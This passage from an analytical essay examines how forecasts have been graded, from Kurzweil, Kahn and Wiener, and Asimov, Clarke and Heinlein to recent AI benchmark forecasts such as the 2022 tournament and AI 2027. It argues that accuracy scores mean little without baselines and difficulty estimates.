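However, the pattern is partly a product of Luu's grading. Kurzweil also predicted that "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" would be in wide use by 2019. Neural networks were widely used by then, but Luu marked the prediction wrong because genetic algorithms weren't. A reader of Armstrong's results argued that people in 1999 would have dismissed this prediction, and that nobody could have foreseen the late progress in speech recognition and translation by extending the trends of the time.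 If the reader is right, the part about neural networks was one of Kurzweil's most difficult correct predictions.

Bold predictions tend to have more parts than dull ones, so marking a whole prediction false when one part is false penalizes bold predictions more. Scoring the parts separately creates the opposite problem, because forecasters get credit for the easy parts. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use by 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's list treated this as two predictions, and one rater marked the first false and the second true. Kurzweil thus scored one out of two even though the only surprising part was wrong, so each part needs its own baseline.

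### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

Professional forecasters usually write more carefully than popular futurists, but their gradings have the same gap. The best-known set is the list of 100 innovations that Kahn and Wiener published in 1967. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had eight technical experts rate each one on this scale:

1. "Bingo": a truly remarkable prediction that has come true.
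2. "Okay": a good prediction that has come true.
3. "Not Yet": it might still happen.
4. "Oops": just wrong.
5. "What?": as in "What were they thinking?"

In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) found that about 45% of the forecasts were accurate, meaning that their average rating was 2 or lower.

The scale mixes difficulty with accuracy, because "Bingo" and "Okay" differ only in how impressed the expert was. If four experts say "Bingo" and four say "Not Yet", the average is exactly 2 and the forecast passes, although half the panel thinks it hasn't happened. If seven say "Okay" and one says "Not Yet", the average is 2.125 and it fails. A dull forecast therefore needed nearly unanimous agreement that it had happened, much more than a remarkable one needed. The experts also judged what was remarkable after they knew the outcomes, so their ratings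 don't measure how difficult a forecast looked in 1967.

Accuracy varied a great deal by field. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, while each of the other eight fields scored below about 50%. "Pervasive business use of computers" was among the four best-rated forecasts, and two kinds of human hibernation were among the four worst. Albright explains that anyone in 1967 could see that computing was getting steadily cheaper and more capable. This may be why the computing forecasts came true, but it also makes them less impressive, because someone who simply continued the trend would probably have got many of them right as well. Kahn and Wiener could have shown more skill in a field where they were right 40% of the time, if the baseline there was 20%.

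Muehlhauser thinks it is hard to say how good the overall result is, because nobody at the time polled experts on the same 100 innovations. The RAND panels of 1964 could provide that comparison for any innovation that appears on both lists.

The evidence on calibration is clearer. After the main list, Kahn and Wiener gave 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Those odds correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so Muehlhauser infers that they gave each item on the main list more than 83%. If they gave every item 90% and 45% came true, their Brier score would be 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every item 50%. They would have been severely overconfident, however difficult the innovations were.

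### Whether and when

In his essay on futurists, Karnofsky also mentions two studies that found professional forecasters to be 76% and 37% accurate overall, and he warns that these numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were. The 76% comes from Kott and Perconti, whose 81 claims about military technology appeared earlier in this report. The 37% is almost certainly from Fye and colleagues (2013), since the other studies he could have meant reported about 45% and 72%.

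Fye and colleagues graded about 300 technology forecasts, using the 30% leeway on timing described earlier. Kott and Perconti report the results as 38 to 39% for horizons of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones. If the overall figure was 37%, only about one forecast in sixteen had a horizon of more than ten years, so the 14% may rest on very few cases.

Kott and Perconti describe their own 76% as far higher than this 14%, but the two studies asked different questions. Kott and Perconti counted a technology if it existed in 2020 or at any time before. Fye and colleagues also required it to arrive at about the right time. Take an event that has a 5% chance of happening each year, and a forecast that dates it 20 years ahead:

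| What counts as success | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| It happens within 20 years | 64% |
| It first happens between 14 and 26 years from now | 22% |

A forecaster with no special knowledge of the event would look nearly three times as accurate under the first rule as under the second. If the event is equally likely to happen each year, that forecaster's chance of success under the second rule is at most about 22%, whatever the yearly chance is. By that rough standard, the forecasts for the next ten years showed some knowledge of timing, but the longer ones did not.

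Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of the forecasts and found that only the method and the horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. The attributes included the technology's maturity and complexity, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Maturity gives some indication of difficulty, since a product is more likely if a prototype already exists, but it doesn't replace an estimate of the probability.

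Forecasts based on quantitative methods were the most accurate overall, while the events that experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually. Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods at predicting when. This is plausible, but the forecasts may have differed in difficulty. People tend to use quantitative methods for things that already follow a measurable trend, which are easier to date by any method.

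### An easy forecast marked wrong

Open Philanthropy hired the same research firm to repeat the exercise with long-range forecasts only. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) drew 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents on subjects from technology to population. The researchers could check 435 of them and analysed 423. They found that forecasts at every horizon beat an "uninformed guess" and that accuracy did not fall as the horizon lengthened. Forecasts about the economy did worst.

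In Open Philanthropy's 2019 review *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser says he doesn't find the uninformed-guess baseline convincing in either study. It assumes that every forecast predicts the date of an event, but many did not. For example, a 1975 document forecast which antennas NASA's deep-space stations would have in 1985. The stations had had those antennas since 1972, so the researchers marked the forecast wrong by 13 years, although it correctly predicted that nothing would change and was probably easy. Another forecast, that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, doesn't predict when an event will happen. Open Philanthropy reports that many forecasts of this type received a timing error of zero. Comparing those with randomly guessed dates makes the forecasters look better than they were.

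Mullins found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, and so did Fye and colleagues. This seems to contradict Muehlhauser's earlier impression, in *Futurism's Track Record*, that futurists are good at judging what is feasible but often too optimistic about how soon it will come. But Mullins measured timing error from the date the event happened, so the comparison leaves out the most over-optimistic forecasts, those of events that still haven't happened.

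### Military technology in 2020

Kott and Perconti offer three measures of accuracy for their 81 claims. The average grade was 0.76, 81% of the claims were at least half true, and 89% pointed to a line of research that had advanced and was still active. The last standard is too generous to be useful, because a forecast of laser weapons by 2020 could pass without any working weapon, as long as people were still making progress on one.

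None of the three figures adjusts for difficulty, and the list contains some very easy claims. One was that "multispectral sensors will be available", although NASA had put one into orbit in 1972. Another, from the late 1990s, was that satellites and "platforms like JSTARS" would track enemy forces, which JSTARS, an American radar aircraft, had already done in the 1991 Gulf War. Other claims were much bolder, such as that an aircraft would lift a combat vehicle with its crew inside and carry it more than 1,500 kilometres.

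Because the list pools five authors' claims, it also includes some that are nearly opposite. One author expected lasers that could shoot down aircraft and another expected no laser weapons at all, and they disagreed in the same way about electromagnetic guns. These four claims are among the nine about weapons for targets in direct view, the category with the lowest average score (0.50). About half of the four were bound to fail whichever author was right, so the average shows very little about how well anyone foresaw such weapons.

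Even so, Kott and Perconti found the same pattern as Albright. Claims about sensors, networks and other information technology averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, at least if the claims were independent. Kott and Perconti suggest that the technologies differed in nature and maturity. If so, the claims about information technology may have been easier.

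How well the forecasters did overall depends on the missing baseline. An average score of 0.76 is equivalent to about 62 hits. If informed officers in the 1990s would have given the claims an average probability of 50%, they would have expected about 40 hits, and the forecasters did extremely well. If the officers' average would have been 75%, they would have expected 61 hits, and the forecasters added nothing. Kott and Perconti nevertheless treat the result as support for using such forecasts to plan research. They repeated the argument to a NATO audience in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), where they put the accuracy at "76% or better".

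### Why better studies are rare

In his review, Muehlhauser wrote that he had found no study of a large and varied collection of long-range forecasts that avoided problems like these. Besides vague wording, missing probabilities and missing baselines, he describes forecasts that are precise but hard to check. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. The available sources had no figures for 2000, and it was also unclear what counts as a city. Difficulty in checking forecasts may also distort the sample. Mullins's team left out more than 40% of its usable forecasts, partly for lack of time and partly for lack of evidence, and forecasts with good evidence may have been easier or harder to get right than the others.

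He also points out that the forecasters had little reason to be accurate. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent studies had ever checked their predictions. A forecaster who expects no check may prefer an interesting prediction to a likely one, so a low hit rate may partly reflect the forecasters' aims.

Muehlhauser thought Tetlock's forecasts came closest to what he wanted, but most of the 25-year ones had not yet come due. Tetlock and his colleagues have since scored those on nuclear weapons and borders, with the results described earlier. They could compare the experts with a base rate because they had fixed the questions and collected probabilities in advance.

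Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions with what later happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions that things would stay the same did no better or worse than predictions of change, so a grader adding baselines to the older lists cannot safely assume that forecasts of "no change" were easy. Technical expertise also made little difference to accuracy.

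The materials for such a regrading already exist. Kott and Perconti print all 81 of their claims, and Mullins's spreadsheets list every forecast with its source and the evidence used to check it. Raters could estimate baselines for both sets from documents from the period, without grading the outcomes again.

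## The grading of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

The gradings of Kurzweil's predictions and of professional forecasts measured accuracy but seldom difficulty. The fullest attempt to record both is Arb's 2022 study of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein for Karnofsky. The graders marked whether each prediction was correct and separately rated its difficulty.

Karnofsky was responding to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had asked how good past thinkers were at predicting the future, leaving aside those who are famous for getting big things right. He wanted people who had predicted things somewhat like advances in AI and had probably thought about them, but whom nobody had picked for their accuracy. He vaguely remembered the phrase "Big Three" of science fiction, searched for it and took the three names that came up. He glanced at their predictions to check that the subjects were relevant, but says he did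 not do this with any other authors.

### From 475 files to 458 predictions

Arb collected 475 digital files of the writers' books, essays and interviews, which cover about a third of their nonfiction. It found predictions by pattern-matching and by reading, and dropped those unrelated to technology. Karnofsky then tabulated the 458 predictions with a horizon of at least 30 years: 66 by Asimov, 325 by Clarke and 67 by Heinlein.

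The study left out fiction so that it would judge the three writers on something they were not famous for. Some fiction got in anyway, because most of Clarke's dated predictions come from his 1986 book about life in 2019, which includes invented scenes. Arb took a prediction of "antideath hormone therapy" from a sentence about a character called Halley Archer, one of flying cars from a passing mention of "stratocruisers", and one of surgically enhanced athletes from an imaginary baseball roster. It marked all three wrong, although Clarke may only have been setting a scene. But Arb gave him a hit for biometric security, based on a scene in which a security system recognises a woman's face and voice.

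The graders rated difficulty on five levels:

1. The prediction was already generally known.
2. It was the consensus among experts.
3. It was speculative but on trend.
4. It was above trend, or oddly detailed.
5. It was prescient, with no trend to go off.

### The published scores

Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*, summarised the results with three measures:

| | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
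|---|---|---|---|
| Strict accuracy on technology | 57% | 48% | 36% |
| Impressive predictions for each embarrassing one | 1.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Average score | 22% | 14% | 11% |

Strict accuracy is the share of predictions marked fully right, with near misses counted as failures. By this measure, the technology predictions in Karnofsky's tables score 48% for Asimov, 43% for Clarke and 35% for Heinlein. The order is the same, but Asimov's lead over Clarke shrinks from nine points to four. The two sets of figures probably differ because of later corrections and Karnofsky's 30-year minimum.

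The other two measures start from a score for each prediction. The numbers in Arb's public spreadsheet for Clarke fit this formula:

score = category weight × log₁₀(horizon in years) × grade × difficulty / 10

The grade is the 2, 1 or 0 that Arb gave each prediction for correctness. The category weight is 1 for a prediction about what technology can do, 0.66 if it also depends on the economy and 0.33 if it also depends on culture. A prediction counts as impressive if it scores more than about 0.5.

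For failed predictions, the spreadsheet calculates

embarrassment = ½ × (1/difficulty + 1/log₁₀(horizon in years)),

and again the cut-off is about 0.5. At Clarke's usual horizon of 33 years, a failure at level 2 has an embarrassment of 0.58 and counts. A failure at level 3 comes to 0.496 and does not.

A prediction can count as "impressive" without having been difficult. Clarke's forecast that robots would inspect nuclear power plants is at level 2 (expert consensus), but it scores 0.61 and counts as impressive because it is purely about technology. His forecast that biofeedback would enter mainstream medicine is at level 4 and also came true, but it scores 0.40 because culture has a low weight. The weights reflect what Karnofsky wanted to know about, not how hard the predictions were. The reward for long horizons is also questionable, since a later deadline usually makes a prediction easier.

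The published figures can be partly checked against 82 rows from the early part of Clarke's file, which is in alphabetical order. Of these, 22 count as impressive and 26 as embarrassing, a ratio of 0.85, close to the published 0.8. Ten of the 22 are at level 2, and one is only a near miss. The average score in these rows is 0.31, about twice Clarke's published 14%, so the published averages must use a different scale or a different set of predictions. In either case they are not hit rates, since a level 5 hit about technology scores 1.5 at 33 years and 1.7 at 50.

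The numbers have also changed since publication, because Arb paid readers to find errors. In the comments on Karnofsky's essay, one reader asked why Asimov would have predicted in 1990 that people would build permanent cities in space within ten years. The data collector rechecked the passage, found no date more precise than the year 3000, and moved the prediction to the unresolved list. Another reader wanted partial credit for Asimov's forecast of three-dimensional television in 2014. The collector refused because Asimov had described a transparent cube that viewers could watch from every side.

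Difficulty ratings changed too. In 1964 Clarke predicted that satellites would let people contact their friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where the friends were. Arb lowered this prediction from level 4 to level 3 after Karnofsky had drafted his essay. Karnofsky disagrees with the change. His strictest category for Clarke covers difficult technology predictions with a definite date, and he finds this prediction more impressive than any left in that category. The category has only 13 predictions, so changing one rating matters.

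### Hits by difficulty

Karnofsky gives combined counts for levels 4 and 5. Subtracting these from the totals gives the counts for levels 1 to 3. The hit rates below treat near misses as wrong.

| | Levels 1–3: right, near miss, wrong | Hit rate | Levels 4–5: right, near miss, wrong | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 13, 7, 18 | 34% | 10, 7, 11 | 36% |
| Clarke | 115, 44, 138 | 39% | 14, 4, 10 | 50% |
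| Heinlein | 18, 6, 25 | 37% | 1, 1, 16 | 6% |

The three writers did about equally well on the easier predictions, with Heinlein slightly ahead of Asimov. Almost all of Heinlein's disadvantage comes from the difficult predictions, where he got one of 18 right. Karnofsky similarly thought many of Heinlein's correct predictions were either hard to interpret or very obvious, such as the prediction that there would be no time travel.

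Clarke has the best hit rate at both levels, yet Karnofsky ranks Asimov first. One reason is that a larger share of Asimov's predictions were difficult. Levels 4 and 5 make up 42% of his predictions, 27% of Heinlein's and 9% of Clarke's. Ten of Asimov's 23 hits were difficult, compared with 14 of Clarke's 129. The ratings do not support Karnofsky's claim that Clarke's predictions "tend to be pretty nonobvious".

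Clarke's hundreds of routine predictions make his book less exciting than Asimov's essays, but they are no reason to mark down his difficult ones. He did at least as well as Asimov on those, and the gap between 14 and 10 out of 28 could easily be luck.

The other reason is that Karnofsky drops near misses, which helps Asimov most. Eight of Asimov's 23 technology predictions were near misses or ambiguous. Without them, his hit rate on technology is 73%, against 51% for Clarke and 41% for Heinlein. Counting them as wrong lowers his rate to 48%. The 73% is also based on only 15 predictions, so his true rate could plausibly be between about 48% and 89%. In the strictest category, Asimov leads Clarke by 83% to 55% when near misses are dropped, but only by 50% to 46% when they count as wrong.

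Whether the difficult hits show skill depends on the baseline, which is the chance that someone with no special insight would get a difficult prediction right. If the baseline was 20% and the predictions were independent, that person would get 10 or more out of 28 right about 4% of the time, and 14 or more about 0.04% of the time. Asimov would then look good and Clarke exceptional. If it was 35%, that person would average about 10 hits and get 14 or more 7% of the time. Arb's difficulty levels have no probabilities attached, so we can't tell from them which baseline is closer.

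### Originality or difficulty

There is a more basic problem with the levels. Difficult predictions should come true less often than easy ones, but for Asimov and Clarke they came true slightly more often. The pattern is clearer in the 82 rows from Arb's file on Clarke:

| Level | Right | Near miss | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Already generally known | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 2. Expert consensus | 15 | 7 | 24 |
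| 3. Speculative but on trend | 11 | 6 | 7 |
| 4. Above trend, or oddly detailed | 3 | 2 | 1 |

If the predictions had been assigned to the right levels, nearly everything at level 1 and most of level 2 should have come true. Instead, wrong predictions outnumber right ones by 24 to 15 at level 2, while right ones are ahead at level 3. The possibility that experts were wrong together does not explain why some predictions are at the lower levels. The "antideath" therapy is at level 1, which would mean it was common knowledge in 1986. Level 2 includes flying cars, robot house servants, the transplant of half a dog's brain and a fusion-powered ship that reaches Mars in nine days, none of which a consensus of experts expected by 2019.

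The graders seem to have rated how original a prediction was, rather than how unlikely it was to come true. Flying cars and robot servants were stock ideas by 1986, so predicting them took no imagination, even though few engineers expected them soon. Hindsight bias is a less likely explanation. The same people graded the predictions and rated their difficulty, but that bias should make hits look easier and failures look harder, which would fill the lower levels with hits.

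Knowing the outcome may have affected the top of the scale in a different way. Level 5 is for "prescient" predictions, and nobody would call a failed prediction prescient. A wild idea with no trend behind it could get a 5 if it came true and a 2 if it did not. The effect on Clarke's results is limited, because only three of his predictions reached level 5, according to a note in his file.

This undermines the scores that use Arb's difficulty levels. "Embarrassing" failures are mostly unoriginal ideas that did not happen, which is not the same as getting an easy question wrong. The levels can still show a reader which predictions were original, but a grader who wants to know whether they were probable needs new estimates from people who do not know the outcomes. Spicer's language-model trial does not provide these estimates because it left out difficulty, which Spicer expected to be "trickier".

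A commenter on Karnofsky's essay suggested looking up what sceptics said at the time and whether their reasons turned out to be right. That would provide much of the missing baseline. Asimov's 1964 prediction that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014 looks cautious today, but it was bold if well-informed people in 1964 expected astronauts there by the 1980s.

### Whether fame selected good predictors

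Karnofsky's case also depends on his choosing the three writers for reasons unrelated to accuracy. He argues that they became famous because their fiction was entertaining at the time. A commenter on his essay replied that writers may need decades to become classics, and may fail to if their imagined futures look ridiculous by then. The commenter gave the example of C. S. Lewis, whose space novels now seem absurd as science. Another commenter pointed out that Asimov was already a well-known futurologist who often discussed the future on television. NASA's *Arthur C. Clarke* likewise calls Clarke a futurist, as well as an engineer and a scientist, under the subtitle "Prophet of the Space Age".

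These objections show that the three were not a random sample of thoughtful people. They knew more about science than most writers and had spent more time thinking about the future, so their results may be better than an ordinary person's would have been. But this doesn't show that they became famous by being right. Heinlein was as much one of the Big Three as the others, and he got one difficult prediction right out of 18. Their fiction also contained large mistakes. According to another commenter, Clarke put hypersonic airliners in the 1970s and Heinlein had a base on Pluto by 2000, yet both are still counted among the classics.

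The choice of texts could matter more than the choice of authors. Arb used whatever nonfiction it could find in digital form, and people may be more likely to digitise and share an old essay if it has aged well. Karnofsky took his examples of Asimov's predictions mainly from a much-discussed 1964 essay about 2014. Scientific American graded that essay and concluded that almost every technology takes longer to arrive than science fiction writers imagine. Vice argued that people choose which old predictions to celebrate for their "resonance, not their correctness". If so, the surviving texts may be more memorable than the missing ones without being more accurate. Grading a random sample of the two thirds that Arb did not have would test this.

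### Karnofsky and Luu

Karnofsky concludes that the three writers' record looks "fine". He says one could call them "mediocre" but not "hopeless", and that they did about as well as a reasonably thoughtful person might do at anything. He admits that he has no clear benchmark and that others may read the same predictions differently.

He expects recent forecasts about AI to be better than the novelists' predictions. He thinks the novelists mostly guessed off the cuff, while recent forecasters have surveyed hundreds of researchers, spent thousands of hours on reports and trained themselves in calibration. But even if only about half of the hard AI forecasts come true, as with Asimov's, he thinks that is enough to take seriously the idea that AI could make this the most important century in history.

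Luu's first objection is that Karnofsky dropped the near misses as well as the ambiguous cases. Arb gave both the same grade, so nobody can apply Luu's rule exactly from the counts, but the answer has to lie between the first two columns here:

| All predictions | Middle grade dropped | Middle grade counted as wrong | Half of the hits counted as wrong too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% | 35% | 17% |
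| Clarke | 47% | 40% | 20% |
| Heinlein | 32% | 28% | 14% |

Luu is right that the choice inflates all three hit rates, by between 3 and 9 points, but that is too small a difference to turn a respectable hit rate into a terrible one.

The second objection is that Arb marked vague statements as right. Luu's examples are convincing, and Clarke's file contains others. Finding out how common they are would require regrading every hit. The last column applies a harsh test that counts half of the hits as failures. Even then, all three writers score above 10%, the best result among the futurists Luu was able to score. Luu accepts that the three would stay well ahead on a stricter count.

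That does not make them better forecasters than Kurzweil, who scored 7%. Luu was a stricter grader than Arb, and nobody has established baselines for either set of predictions. The three novelists may have made safer predictions.

Luu's third objection is that these hit rates are weak evidence about the accuracy of precise forecasts. Arb itself reported that the predictions were usually very vague and that almost none named a technology, a measure and a year. Recent AI forecasters often give probabilities for particular dates. A vague claim can come true in far more ways than a precise one, so a 45% hit rate on vague claims is no guide to the hit rate on precise ones. Regrading the novelists cannot fix this, and Karnofsky does not account for it.

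The extra effort behind recent forecasts is harder to assess. One reader of Karnofsky's essay guessed that the reports he relies on would do somewhat worse than the Big Three, because their authors are trying to look respectable. The data collector answered that the novelists also had a strong bias, towards being entertaining. Neither had results to support their view, and Arb's data include no serious forecasters to compare with the novelists.

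Another reader thought that the predictions in the study concerned changes too small to tell us much about AI that could do science faster than people. This is a serious problem for Karnofsky's argument, because a hit rate depends on what was predicted as well as on who predicted it. Asimov's correct prediction that people would read documents on a phone screen is weak evidence about whether he could have foreseen a transformation of the whole economy.

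The study includes little about AI itself. Six of the 82 rows from Clarke's file are labelled "AI", of which two are hits, two are near misses and two are failures. One of the hits is the vague remark about values for military robots. The other is Clarke's suggestion in 1960 that the first thinking machines might be grown rather than built. The idea is striking given how developers now train neural networks, but he introduced it with "it is even possible".

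## The records of people who forecast AI

Recent forecasts about AI are easier to grade than Asimov's or Clarke's because they usually give a quantity and a date, and often a probability. But few of the forecasts whose dates have passed were made more than about three years ahead, so they can show who foresaw the recent surge in AI but not who can forecast well thirty years ahead.

### The 2022 tournament

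From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts on these subjects, and others were *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The tournament had 172 questions, and 38 had resolved by mid-2025. The institute graded these itself, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasters with simple baselines. Few gradings of AI forecasts make this comparison.

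On AI, both groups expected much less than happened. These are the probabilities they gave to four results:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
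| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts assigned the actual results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but neither group did well. Scoring each result as a yes-or-no question gives an average Brier score of 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts, both worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

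Averaging explains part of this. The four AI questions are about a tenth of the set, so a gap of 0.24 on them adds only 0.025 to the difference in overall scores. The superforecasters could offset that by scoring 0.028 better on each of the other 34 questions, which is roughly the difference between forecasting 10% and 20% for an event that doesn't happen.

If both groups had scored 0.01 on each of those 34 questions, the superforecasters' overall score would have been 0.095 and the experts' 0.070. Both scores look excellent, and nobody could tell from them that either group had been badly wrong about AI. A grader can prevent this by reporting each subject separately and scoring every question against its own baseline.

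The experts did worse than the superforecasters on some questions about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines for removing carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but were closer to the truth only on AI. This may be a coincidence, since the experts on AI and on climate were different people. But a general belief that technology moves quickly would produce the same pattern without any special insight into AI.

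Individual forecasters easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but they did not beat simple forecasts of "no change" or a continued trend. "No change" would have been wrong about all four AI results, but it did well overall because many of the other questions concerned unlikely events that never happened or quantities that moved slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. There is weak evidence that the median beat "no change", but not that it beat the trend.

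Singling out four surprising results favours whoever expected the most progress, as with the economists who became famous after 2008. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a similar underestimate in an earlier experiment. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023, and both AI experts and superforecasters expected too little progress. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind missed by the widest margins. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated.

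### A survey about 2025

People who follow AI closely did much better over a single year. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast AI progress by the end of that year, and 421 answered. They came mostly through the site's newsletter and X posts, and half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, so they were not a representative sample of informed opinion.

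The research group Epoch AI published the results together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, which produced the AI 2027 scenario. The questions suited that scenario, since about half concerned benchmarks related to automating AI research. The analysis did not score the forecasts against a baseline, but the survey recorded the starting values, so a grader can add "no change". In this table the starting scores include those of OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024:

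| | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Median's error | Error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 | 9.2 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 | 47 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 | 48.1 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 | 16.7 |
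| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | $14.4bn | $25.7bn |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The median forecast beat "no change" on all five benchmarks, though on SWE-bench Verified the forecast of 88% was only slightly closer to the result than the starting score of 72%. On public concern, the median did far worse than "no change".

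Revenue was the largest miss. The $4.7 billion printed in the survey included an OpenAI figure from August 2024, and the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from the printed figure. Applying the same growth to $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion, so the outdated starting point explains less than half of the error. The rest arose because revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year, while many respondents who explained their reasoning had extrapolated twofold or threefold growth.

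Respondents to the survey also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, about the same as a forecaster would get by answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone, and OpenAI decided the outcomes, so respondents had to predict the company's behaviour as well as its technology.

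All these figures describe the median forecast, not individual forecasts. Carlini (2025), a computer scientist, asked readers for 90% confidence intervals on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, and found a sign of individual overconfidence before any outcomes were known. One question was what share of human competitors the best AI would beat in a programming contest. The readers' intervals for this question were so narrow and scattered that no possible answer falls inside more than half of them. If the readers had been well calibrated on it, about 90% of the intervals would contain the answer.

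### The pace of AI 2027

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They used a "pace of progress" multiplier instead of a hit rate. A pace of 1 means that a quantity changed as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the scenario predicted that AI company valuations would reach $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, six months after publication, so a simple calculation gives a pace of about a third.

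They put overall progress on the quantitative predictions at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A preliminary update in July 2026, which had more data, raised this to about 75%. The figure depends on the averaging method. Averages over categories of prediction were between 58% and 66%, while the mean over individual predictions was 75% and the median 84%. They used the less flattering method, averaging over categories, for their headline figure.

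Scoring by pace is useful for a scenario like this because it gives credit for predictions that come true somewhat late. But the result can depend on which version of the forecast is scored. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of coding tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. Progress on this measure was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the authors' April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the curve they had published, which contained an error. Both comparisons are informative, but a grader should score the published curve, because readers could not have seen the typical run.

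A pace of 65% doesn't show whether the scenario was more accurate than other people's expectations, and the authors used no baseline. But we can work out which baselines it would beat. Suppose a quantity grows steadily, and count the scenario's predicted change as 100%. If the actual change was 65%, the scenario was off by 35 points, and a prediction of no change was off by 65. Anyone who expected between 30% and 100% of the scenario's change would have been closer. At a pace of 75%, that range is 50% to 100%. The scenario was therefore more accurate than people who expected very little change, but less accurate than people who expected the same things to happen somewhat more slowly.

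Forecast accuracy varied widely from one quantity to another. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, so a forecast of no change would have been much closer. The scenario also predicted that OpenAI's revenue would reach $18 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. The AI Digest respondents, who answered a few months earlier, expected only $16 billion for three companies combined.

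Lifland and Kokotajlo also judged most of the scenario's qualitative predictions to be on pace, which is harder to check. They call its description of 2025 AIs that "function more like employees" fairly accurate. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks a similar prediction, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, as a miss. Neither prediction sets a threshold for what would count as correct, so both grades could be reasonable.

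### Who underestimated AI

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' forecasts over 18 months. Todd, who writes about AI and careers, concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Many of the comparisons came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey by the Forecasting Research Institute that Todd joined in August 2025. Todd graded the forecasts and chose which ones to discuss. The comparison has no formal baseline, but the panel members answered the same questions, so their forecasts show what informed contemporaries expected.

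Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd's forecast was far too low, but it was closer than most of the panel's, and a score based on gain would credit Todd for that. On METR's 80% measure, most people expected AI to handle three-hour tasks by the end of 2026, while Todd forecast six-hour tasks. AI reached three hours in April.

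The largest error was about mathematics. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted it. One correct prediction is weak evidence of Schmidt's forecasting skill until someone counts his other predictions.

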